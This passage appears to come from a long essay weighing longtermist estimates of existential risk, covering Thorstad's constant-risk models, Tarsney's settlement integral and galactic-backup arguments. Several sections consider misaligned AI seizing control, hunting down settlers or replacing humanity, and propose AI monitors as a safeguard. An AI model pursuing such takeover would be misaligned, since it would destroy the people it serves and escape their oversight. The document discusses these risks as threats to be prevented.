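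Many of the people who worry most about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% this century. It would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low for a billion years to give humanity even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long. In a blog version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, Thorstad grants that Bostrom's calculation isn't strictly false but calls it badly misleading, because people today can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but not in the millionth.

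In the comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied that a safety measure only has to get humanity through this century, and that later centuries may become safe for other reasons. According to Ord, Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that risk will fall far enough. Extinction risk that low does occur in nature, since the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years.

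Ord is right to separate the two, but a one-in-a-million chance of a safe future is too small to support Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. A 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction in this century's risk, times a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of a safe future, times 10<sup>16</sup> lives, comes to 100 lives. To get a hundred million from a future on Earth, Bostrom has to be nearly certain that humanity will last a billion years if it survives this century. If he is less certain, he needs his much larger totals for space settlement and digital minds, which the "conservative" figure was meant to leave out.

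### The dangers that remain

Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow soon. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works this out with a model that Ord first proposed. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r*. The model counts a century's value only if humanity gets through it, so this century contributes (1 − *r*)*v*, the next contributes (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>*v*, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

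V = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + …] = (1 − *r*)*v* ÷ *r*

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century goes up by *f* × *r*. Getting through is worth *v* for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, and these add up to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

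The risk cancels out. When *r* is high, there is more risk to remove but less future to save.

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4*v* | 99*v* |
| Value of getting through this century | 5*v* | 100*v* |
| Extra chance of survival from halving this century's risk | 10 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Gain | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* |

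Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value. If a century holds ten billion lives, halving the risk is worth five billion. Halving a 20% risk would also save, on average, 800 million of the people alive today, so in this model counting future generations raises the stakes about sixfold, compared with a trillionfold or more in the galaxy-scale estimates.

If we measure the reduction in percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth *v* when the risk is 1% per century, but only a twentieth of *v* when it is 20%. People who argue that existential risk is very high usually want to show how much prevention matters, but their high estimates weaken that case unless they also expect the risk to fall later. Ord had made much the same point in his book *The Precipice*.

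Thorstad applies this to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, then also limits the programme's effect to this century. The table shows the cost per year of life saved.

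| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | With 20% total risk | Also limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so every estimate in the last column makes the programme a worse buy than bed nets. The result depends a lot on the 20%, though. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost in the top row falls to between $25 and $50, even if the programme only works for this century. (Thorstad prints $13 for the lower figure, which would require the biological risk to be higher than the total risk.)

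### A galaxy under constant risk

A constant *v* poorly describes a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. *High risk, low reward* also considers a value that grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers moved outwards in all directions at a steady speed. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains about 60*v* if the risk is 20% per century, about 73,500*v* if it is 2%, and 75 billion *v* if it is 0.02%. The risk no longer cancels out, and prevention is worth far more when the risk is low.

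With its arithmetic corrected, Newberry's method gives 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> lives per century for a full Milky Way. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. At a 20% risk per century, the chance that humanity lasts that long is about 10<sup>−97</sup>, so a full galaxy adds essentially nothing to the expected number of lives. At a 1% risk per century, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and a galaxy filled in 100,000 years would still add about 10<sup>28</sup> lives. If filling it took a million years, it would add far less than one life.

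The Solar System is much closer, so background risk is less likely to prevent people from settling it. If people could fill it within a thousand years, it would add about 10<sup>19</sup> lives even with a 20% risk in every century. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, similarly replies that a space civilisation certain to destroy itself after 10,000 years could still create immense value first, for example by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. To answer these arguments, Thorstad has to argue that people probably wouldn't fill the space available to them.

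### Will there be that many people?

Thorstad objects that demographers don't expect the population to stay anywhere near the Earth's carrying capacity. For most of history, more food meant more people, but this is no longer true in rich countries. Parents are choosing to have fewer children even though the world could feed more. The global fertility rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in 2022 the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline.

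Thorstad relies most on a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears. If fertility settles permanently at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. The total is so small because each generation would be about 80% as large as the one before. With about four billion people born per generation now, future births would total roughly 4 billion × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 20 billion. At 1.8 children per woman, the total is about 30 billion.

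This lowers Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives by a factor of more than 300,000. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, as in his example, would then save 200 to 300 future lives, plus about 80 of the people alive today.

Thorstad says the result doesn't depend on the precise fertility rate, which is true between 1.0 and 1.8. But at a rate slightly above two, each generation replaces itself and the number of future lives has no limit. The projection therefore depends mostly on fertility staying below replacement until hardly anyone is left, which would take many centuries. If the population instead levelled off at one billion and nothing else went wrong, the total would again be Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Even a 1% chance of that would add 10<sup>14</sup> expected lives, thousands of times more than the projection.

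He responds to the usual reasons for expecting a recovery. Religious groups with large families might come to make up most of the population, but their birth rates are falling too, and many of their children leave the group or want smaller families. Technology might make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours all arrived while fertility was falling. These points make a quick recovery less likely, but they are much weaker evidence about the next thousand years, let alone the next million.

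Thorstad leaves digital minds out of the population estimates, which is a bigger gap in the argument. Thorstad also notes that digital minds programmed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. Most of the largest galaxy-scale totals count digital minds, so falling human birth rates are weak evidence against those totals.

### A small chance of a very safe future

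Most who reply to Thorstad accept his algebra but reject the assumption that risk stays constant. The time of perils hypothesis is that extinction risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad argues that the case for it is inconclusive. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that an inconclusive case is enough to make the expected stakes astronomical. They would be astronomical even if a theory on which little is at stake deserved 99% credence and one on which the stakes are astronomical deserved 1%.

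Thorstad's model makes it easy to check this. Let *p* be the credence that risk falls to a safe level *s* right after this century, and suppose that otherwise it stays at *r* forever. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk then gains

*f* × *v* × [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*r* ÷ *s*)]

Take a risk of 20% now and a safe level of one in ten million per century, at which humanity would last a billion years on average. Halving this century's risk then gains:

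| Credence in the safe future | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5*v* |
| 1 in 2 million | *v* |
| 1% | 10,000*v* |
| 100% | 1,000,000*v* |

A 1% credence in the safe period makes the reduction 20,000 times more valuable than it is in Thorstad's model. With ten billion lives per century, the reduction is worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives, even if nobody leaves the Earth. But the safe period has to start soon. If the 20% risk per century lasted for 50 centuries first, humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach it, and the gain would fall back to about 0.7*v*.

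Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding a given catastrophe. Together these reduce the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% to 10%. It also argues that a constant risk is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear war could happen in any century, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity faces only once. A well-behaved superintelligence might also remove the other dangers. *High risk, low reward* leaves this last argument aside as too complicated for one paper. That was reasonable for a paper on existential risk in general, but it means its model omits one of the main reasons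 people give for expecting AI to make the future either very short or very long.

### Why 1%?

Thorstad replied to Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calling this style of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". The version of the time of perils behind the largest estimates claims that risk is 10% to 20% this century, that it falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it then stays low for a million or a billion years without exception. Thorstad sees no reason to start with a 1% probability that all of these are true. He compares this version to the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give that a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>.

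The comparison with the carols isn't very convincing. In the discussion of Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, David Mathers pointed out that risk could fall in many different ways, while the carols are one absurdly specific outcome. People also want to survive and will try to reduce the risk. The claims also support one another, since a civilisation able to reduce its risk 10,000-fold has probably learned something about keeping it low.

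Chappell added in the same discussion that his 1% was only an illustration, and that neither side can treat its own starting point as correct until the other disproves it. Thorstad explained that he doesn't publish a probability for the time of perils because his papers don't contain enough evidence to support one. That's a fair reason, but his conclusion depends on that probability. In the example above, a credence of one in a thousand would still make the reduction 2,000 times more valuable than it is in the constant-risk model.

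A commenter on Chappell's post defended Thorstad differently, arguing that anyone who gives the time of perils a 10% credence must think that extinction in some distant century, given survival until then, is almost impossible, which also sounds overconfident. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that risk could fall quite slowly, in proportion to one over the number of centuries survived, and still give an infinite expected future.

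But the expected future grows towards that infinity very slowly. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven after that, and so on. Over the next billion years, the expected future is about 58 centuries, compared with four under a constant 20% risk. So if people stay on Earth, Thorstad's conclusion mostly holds even if risk slowly declines. It is much weaker if they settle the galaxy. If they filled it within a million years and kept it full until stars stop forming, the same slow decline would give about 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives.

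### What survives if the credence is granted

If Thorstad accepts a 1% chance of a safe future, Bostrom's estimate falls from a hundred million lives to one million. That is still a huge benefit from a tiny reduction in risk, but Bostrom can no longer call his starting figure conservative.

The constant-risk result still holds in the other 99% of cases, where preventing a catastrophe this century gains at most about a century. Nearly all the expected benefit comes from futures that are dangerous now and safe later, which are easy to overcount. A commenter on *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, noted that if humanity survives for 79 centuries, the risk was probably always lower than people thought. That possibility is a good reason to expect a longer future, but it doesn't make safety work today more valuable.

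Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Halving this century's risk gains 0.5*v*, because the gain is the same in both cases. Multiplying the averages gives a much larger figure. The average risk this century is about 10% and the expected future is about 500*v*, so halving the risk would appear to gain 5% of 500*v*, or 25*v*. That figure is wrong because it applies the high risk from one case to the long future from the other. Another commenter in the same thread warned about this error. For AI, it means that we can't simply multiply one forecaster's high P(doom) by another's estimate of a long future.

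A weaker version of Thorstad's point about population still holds. An estimate of future lives needs a probability that people will want to fill the available space, as well as the number who would fit. Ord agrees that the estimates should include cases of permanent population collapse, though he doubts that this would change the average much.

Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes". No single objection has to defeat the longtermist if many of them each reduce the estimate by a few orders of magnitude. Eight separate factors of 1% would reduce Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives to a single life, but would leave 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> of the 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> lives in the corrected Milky Way estimate. The galaxy's expected contribution would fall below the ten billion lives of one ordinary century on Earth only if the combined probability of everything it requires were less than about 2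 in 10<sup>31</sup>. Thorstad might accept a probability that low, but his three corrections don't establish it.

Prevention may be worthwhile even if he is right about all of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing disasters such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very long-run future. They also think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

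## How long a galactic civilisation would last

A galaxy-scale population can exist only if the risk is low enough for people to reach other stars and stay there. Moving to those stars could raise or lower the risk. People on many planets are harder to wipe out than people on one, but every new settlement is another place where a galaxy-wide disaster could begin.

### Tarsney's model

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Christian Tarsney, 2023) compares two ways of spending $1 million to show how much depends on the risk. One is health programmes in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is research that makes an existential catastrophe slightly less likely. Tarsney's example is research on pandemics, but the model also works for misaligned AI.

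The benefit of preventing a catastrophe lasts only until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether anyone prevented the catastrophe. Suppose the research prevents human extinction in 2080. If a war kills everyone in the year 50,000, the research makes no difference from then on. It also stops making a difference once another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth, or arrived from elsewhere, to take humanity's place if humanity had gone extinct.

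Tarsney assumes that people start settling other stars in 1,000 years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the grant is

EV = *p* × ∫ [*v*<sub>e</sub> + *v*<sub>s</sub> × *n*(*s*(*t* − *t*<sub>l</sub>))] × e<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t*

The integral runs from *t* = 0 to *t* = *t*<sub>f</sub>. One unit of value is 10,000 years of healthy life, so the research beats the health programmes if EV is above 1.

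- *p* is the amount by which the grant raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years. Tarsney uses 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.
- *t* is the time in years, starting 1,000 years from now. *t*<sub>f</sub> is when the last stars burn out, 10<sup>14</sup> years later.
- *v*<sub>e</sub> is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, which Tarsney puts at six billion healthy life-years, or 600,000 units.
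- *v*<sub>s</sub> is the value per year of each settled star. Tarsney assumes an average of 300 million people per star, which makes 30,000 units.
- *n*(*x*) is the number of stars within *x* light years of Earth. There are about 200 billion within 130,000 light years, which takes in the whole Milky Way, and they are much sparser beyond that.
- *s* is the speed of settlement, 0.1 light years per year, and *t*<sub>l</sub> is when settlement begins, which Tarsney sets to zero.
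- *r* is the rate of nullifying events per year, and e<sup>−*rt*</sup> is the chance that none has happened by time *t*.

Tarsney deliberately chose a very low value for *p*, the increase in the chance of survival from spending a million dollars. The value is based on the assumption that if everyone worked only on survival for 1,000 years, they would raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work.

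### Why a tenfold change in *r* matters so much

On average, the first nullifying event comes after 1/*r* years. If *r* falls tenfold, people have ten times as long to spread, so they get ten times as far and reach 1,000 times as many stars. They also have about ten times as long to live around those stars. The total value therefore rises 10,000-fold.

The integral gives the same result. If the galaxy has *d* stars per cubic light year, people have reached (4/3)π*d*(*st*)<sup>3</sup> of them by time *t*. The integral of *t*<sup>3</sup>e<sup>−*rt*</sup> from zero to infinity is 6/*r*<sup>4</sup>, so the settled stars contribute

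8π × *p* × *v*<sub>s</sub> × *d* × *s*<sup>3</sup> ÷ *r*<sup>4</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> ÷ *r*<sup>4</sup>

This holds while settlement is still within the Milky Way. The table gives Tarsney's results for the $1 million grant and a recalculation in which nobody goes beyond the galaxy.

| *r* per year | Risk per century | Tarsney's result | Milky Way only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
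| 0.001 | 10% | 3.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| 0.000135 | 1.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.1% | 3.3 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>4</sup> |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.01% | 4.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1 in a million | 4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1 in 100 million | 4.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

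In the top row, nearly all the value comes from people on Earth, because settlers hardly get anywhere before the first nullifying event. In the lower rows, settlers have time to fill the galaxy, which takes 1.3 million years at a tenth of light speed. Beyond that point, a tenfold fall in *r* only makes the full galaxy last ten times as long. Tarsney's figures rise faster than this because they include settlers who go on to other galaxies. His bottom figure depends on stars staying as dense as in the Virgo Supercluster for billions of light years, and it leaves out the expansion of space. The last column is the better guide for a galaxy-scale population.

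The research beats the health programmes if *r* is below 0.000135 per year, which Tarsney thinks is towards the high end of plausible values. If people never leave the Solar System, *r* has to be below about 0.000000012. Both thresholds assume the very low *p*. Tarsney also mentions an estimate which implies that $1 million could cut the risk by one in ten million. With that *p*, the research would beat the health programmes at any *r* below about 6% per year, even if nobody ever left Earth. It may therefore be fairly easy to show that the grant is worthwhile, but impossible to say within ten orders of magnitude how much good it does.

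### Why *r* is so hard to estimate

Tarsney is reasonably confident that *r* is below 1% per year. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney knows of is the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity will not survive the century. This equals about 0.7% per year, and there is no obvious reason for the far future to be worse. If humanity does last another 1,000 years, its survival will suggest that the dangers are not extreme. But nothing sets a lower limit on *r*, and Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out even 10<sup>−20</sup> per year.

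Besides catastrophes, *r* includes the rate at which a replacement for humanity would appear. For aliens, this depends on how often intelligent life arises, and plausible estimates of that span more than 200 orders of magnitude. A new intelligent species on Earth is easier to think about, because the early steps from chemistry to animals have already happened here. However, we have only one example of the later steps, and we couldn't be asking the question unless they had succeeded at least once. Tarsney thinks replacements of both kinds probably appear less than once in a million years.

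An AI catastrophe may need a lower *r* than a pandemic. After a pandemic, nothing would stop another species from evolving and building a civilisation. A misaligned AI that kept control of the galaxy could prevent that, so the loss might last much longer. (Whether the AI itself should count as a replacement is a separate question.)

### Will the dangerous period end?

Tarsney keeps *r* constant only from 1,000 years on. Elliott Thornley points out in a *Summary* of the paper that this allows for a time of perils before then. That period would have to be short for reducing risk now to be very valuable, though. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century during the perils and 0.01% afterwards, and calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of life at today's level if the perils last two centuries, but only 27 if they last ten.

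The danger may pass partly because people become wiser. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and more united, and so take better care of its future. Thorstad replies that many countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as they do. Even if that made it care 20 times as much about extinction, the effect would be far smaller than the largest estimates require. But this counts only how much governments care. A united world would also have fewer wars and no rival powers racing to build dangerous weapons or AI, which might reduce the risk by much more than a factor of 20.

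Risk may also fall because people become richer. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, extra consumption matters less as people get wealthier, while survival matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that new technology causes most of the danger and consumption causes little of it. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations.

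The most relevant argument for a galactic civilisation is that its settlements can back one another up. In a comment on Stone's 2025 post about interstellar travel, Ord imagines planets that each have a 10% chance per century of destroying themselves. If the survivors can always resettle a dead planet, humanity dies out only when every planet fails in the same century. The chance of that is 1% with two planets and one in a million with six.

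Ord adds that the number of settlements can grow quite slowly and still give humanity a chance of lasting forever. Suppose there are two settlements from the tenth century onwards, four from the hundredth, six from the thousandth, and so on, with two more for each tenfold increase in time. There would be only 12 settlements by the millionth century, but if nothing else could go wrong, humanity would have about a 37% chance of never dying out. This is because the risk of extinction per century would fall fast enough to keep the total risk over all centuries below 100%.

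### How much distance helps against AI

Backups work well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which strike one planet at a time. Tarsney and Ord both think these are minor dangers compared with AI and engineered diseases. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes the risk from misaligned AI as "almost completely correlated" between planets, meaning an AI that destroyed one would probably destroy them all.

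Rendall (2024) disagrees in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. An AI that spreads as information needs somebody to receive it, and some settlers will have left Earth to get away from everyone else. They could refuse all contact, perhaps using their own superintelligence to enforce the rule. Most settlements might still fall, but humanity would have a long future if even a few survived. Rendall also doubts that distant settlements would fight many wars, since they would have little to fight over and would struggle to reach each other. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, similarly rejects his view that settlers would be trapped in endless conflict.

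In the comments, titotal replied that a hostile AI wouldn't need anyone to receive it. It could send automated weapons, which is far easier than sending a colony, and a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits on other worlds, but titotal pointed out that the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth. If an AI would kill them because it wanted every available resource for computing, it would have the same reason to attack Pluto.

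I find titotal more convincing about the Solar System than about the stars, where the outcome depends heavily on speed. Suppose settlers leave at a tenth of light speed, and 1,000 years later a hostile AI sets off after them at half light speed. They have a lead of 100 light years, and the AI catches up in 250 years. If the AI can't travel faster than the settlers, it never catches those who keep moving, but it does reach any who stop to settle. Either way, distance gives people time to prepare, but that helps only if they can build something able to resist the AI.

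### More places for a disaster to start

Stone's argument is about disasters that distance cannot stop. To illustrate, suppose each of Ord's planets has, on top of its 10% chance of destroying itself, a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying all the others as well. Adding planets lowers the total risk at first, to a minimum of seven in a million per century with about six planets. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63% per century.

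For a galaxy with *N* independent systems, each with a chance *h* per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about *N* × *h* when that is small

With 10<sup>11</sup> systems, *h* has to be far below 10<sup>−11</sup>:

| Goal for the whole galaxy | Highest *h* per system |
|---|---|
| 1.3% risk per century, Tarsney's break-even point | 1.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |
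| 0.1% per century | 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| 1 in 100 million per century | 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| An average future of 2.5 trillion years, as in Newberry's estimate | 4 × 10<sup>−22</sup> |

Ord thinks humanity might get its total risk down to 1% per century within a few centuries without too much trouble, but he is much less sure that it could get the risk for each system down to 10<sup>−13</sup>.

The danger would also build up long before the galaxy was full. If people took 1.3 million years to fill it, they would accumulate about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> system-centuries in that time (one system-century is one settled system for one century). If *h* is 10<sup>−11</sup>, they should expect the first disaster after about 170,000 years, when only 0.2% of the systems would be settled.

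However, a disaster would take time to spread across the galaxy. Even vacuum decay can't spread faster than light, which takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. In a full galaxy with *h* at 10<sup>−11</sup>, a new disaster would start about once a century, but a typical system would survive for roughly 10,000 to 30,000 years before one reached it.

Stone's argument also limits the number of future lives. Every system-century adds the same amount of life and the same amount of risk. If the first disaster ended everything immediately, the expected number of system-centuries before it would be 1/*h*, however quickly people spread. Settling more stars would only mean reaching that number sooner. This is why Ord says that, in the worst case, settling other systems might add no expected value compared with staying in one.

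With *h* at 10<sup>−11</sup>, the limit is 10<sup>11</sup> system-centuries. At Newberry's 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> people per system, that is 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> lives, and the slow spread of destruction might raise the total a few hundredfold. Stone's argument would therefore remove most of the corrected Milky Way estimate of 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> lives, but would still leave about 10<sup>16</sup> times as many as a million years on Earth.

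### Are the systems really independent?

Several commenters on Stone's post questioned the assumption that each system's risk is independent of the others'. Michael St Jules compared the situation to flipping a coin without knowing whether it is fair or has heads on both sides. A long run of heads suggests that the coin has no tails, not that tails is due.

In the same way, if there is a 30% chance that physics allows no galaxy-ending disasters, the chance that none ever happens is at least 30%, even with 10<sup>11</sup> systems and trillions of years. Stone replied that a civilisation would need to know it had the two-headed coin, and couldn't easily tell it from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. This is a serious problem for guaranteeing safety, but less of one for estimating expected lives, because the estimate can include both possibilities.

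People could also deliberately make the systems less independent, an option Stone discusses in the sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026). If every system ran the same software, they would all behave in much the same way, and the chance of a disaster would be close to either zero or one. But they would also share the same faults, so a single software error could end all of them, as could one misaligned AI in charge of the updates.

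### Could anyone defend a galaxy?

In 2025 Stone listed ten possible threats, with a guess at whether each is possible and whether it would end a galactic civilisation:

| Threat | Possible? | Would end a galactic civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |

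The other five are more speculative, and Stone gave each a 10% chance of being possible. If all ten are independent, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one is both real and deadly.

Most of that comes from threats that somebody might be able to fight. Stone argued that destruction is always easier than defence once technology is advanced enough. Lukas Finnveden replied that a civilisation with advanced technology could watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they became too strong. An attacker also has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target from very far away, and the target can dodge. A commenter on Rendall's post cited an estimate that a laser works only within about one light second, less than the distance to the Moon, against a target that can react. By the 2026 sequel, Stone too was leaning towards defence.

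If defenders can always stop machines, aliens and hostile superintelligences, the 99.6% falls to 74%. Most of the remaining risk comes from vacuum decay, which nobody could see coming or survive. The size of that risk depends mainly on whether anyone could cause it. Stone assumed that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden disagreed, giving the example of a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms. Physicists can work out how it would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms of matter. If nobody can trigger vacuum decay either, the figure falls to 48%.

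Prevention may be easier than defence. Buck, another commenter, suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything catastrophic. Ord suggested that most systems might hold no people, or people who live in virtual worlds and can't affect anything outside. Far fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> independent systems might then be able to start a disaster. Stone accepts that something like this could work, but the government it requires would have to reach every settlement, know about every possible danger and be impossible to overthrow, even if it turned out to be cruel or mistaken.

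To estimate the loss from an AI takeover, we need the *r* that humanity would face if it avoided the takeover. One commenter, Sharmake, expects superintelligence to arrive well before anyone settles other stars. If so, in most futures where people reach the stars, they have learned to control very capable AI, or at least to live safely with it. They would then have much better monitors than anyone could build today, which is a good reason to expect a lower *r* in those futures. People who avoided a takeover by luck, or by never building such an AI, would not have this advantage.

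### What could narrow the range

A long record of safety is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If a civilisation has gone *T* years without a disaster, it can be 95% confident only that the rate *r* is below about 3/*T* per year. It would need 22,000 years without a disaster to show that *r* is below Tarsney's break-even point, and 30 billion years, about twice the age of the universe, to show that *r* is below 10<sup>−10</sup>.

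Astronomers can estimate natural dangers better. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026) uses simulations of galaxies to model how often supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, close encounters between stars and radiation from quasars would wipe out life on planets. It also finds that the Milky Way is a typical home for habitable planets. Better figures would help show how many backups a young interstellar civilisation needs. They would be of little use for predicting how long a galaxy-wide civilisation would last, because it could survive most of these events and has more to fear from its own technology.

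The silence of the galaxy is harder to interpret, since other civilisations may be rare or may not last. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) points out that signals sent from anywhere in the galaxy over the past 100,000 years or so could be reaching Earth now. The number of civilisations around at any time is roughly the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. The silence would therefore suggest that they usually last less than a million years if one appeared every million years, but we could infer almost nothing about how long they last if one appeared only every ten billion years. Finding signs of simple life on many planets would make the first case more likely, and so would point to a less favourable value of *r*.

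Joseph Chu, commenting on Stone's post, was more hopeful. He argued that other civilisations could have had billions of years' head start, yet none has destroyed the galaxy, so perhaps it can't be done. Stone answered that if one had, nobody would be here to notice. That reply works well for vacuum decay, but less well for slower or less thorough disasters, which should have left some visible damage.

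A collapse followed by a recovery is not a nullifying event, so research on collapse also needs careful interpretation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) studies civilisations that collapse and recover, and cites work suggesting that periods of advanced technology are more likely to be short than long. If a civilisation spent half its time collapsed, its future would be worth about half as much. Doubling *r* while people were still spreading through the galaxy would reduce the value far more, dividing it by 16.

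Physicists may be able to settle part of the question sooner. Better measurements of particles at high energies could show whether vacuum decay is possible, and better theory could show how much energy would trigger it. If it is impossible, one of the most worrying dangers on Stone's list could be removed. But Stone suspects that the list contains fewer than half of the dangers that exist.

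## What would be lost if a misaligned AI replaced humanity

A misaligned AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy itself, whereas after an asteroid killed everyone, nobody from Earth would be left to do so. The loss from an AI catastrophe therefore depends on D, the difference in value per life between the future without the catastrophe and the future with it. Some writers think D is about the whole value of a good life, while others think it could be zero or even negative.

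### A disaster for eight billion people

Matthew Barnett argued in January 2026 that an AI takeover would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not an astronomical loss. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces for training AI to automate all work (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, 2025). Before that, Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, according to Fortune. The Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026) says that Mechanize has since lost its founding team in a hiring deal with Google, but Besiroglu is the only founder it names as having moved. Mechanize stood to profit from faster AI progress, though that doesn't make Barnett's argument wrong.

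Bostrom argued for putting safety before speed on the assumption that a catastrophe would leave no civilisation behind. Barnett accepts this assumption for a giant asteroid. But an AI able to defeat humanity could presumably also build a civilisation and spread through space, so he calls the result a "catastrophe of replacement". He compares it to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next. In his view, people who find replacement by AI uniquely terrible mostly value the human species as a category, which an impartial utilitarian has no reason to do.

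If Barnett is right, the case for delaying AI depends on how the delay would affect people alive now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people might die of diseases and ageing that faster medical progress could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point reduction would save 800 million lives in expectation, far more than the roughly 100 million that would be lost to a one-year delay at that rate. A one-point reduction would save only 80 million. But if extinction also meant losing 10<sup>30</sup> future lives, a one-point reduction would save 10<sup>28</sup> lives in expectation, which would easily justify the ten-year delay.

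Some astronomical risk remains even on this view. An AI might kill everyone and then break down, leaving the galaxy as empty as if an asteroid had wiped out humanity. Barnett estimates about a 1% chance that all intelligent life dies out this century, from any cause.

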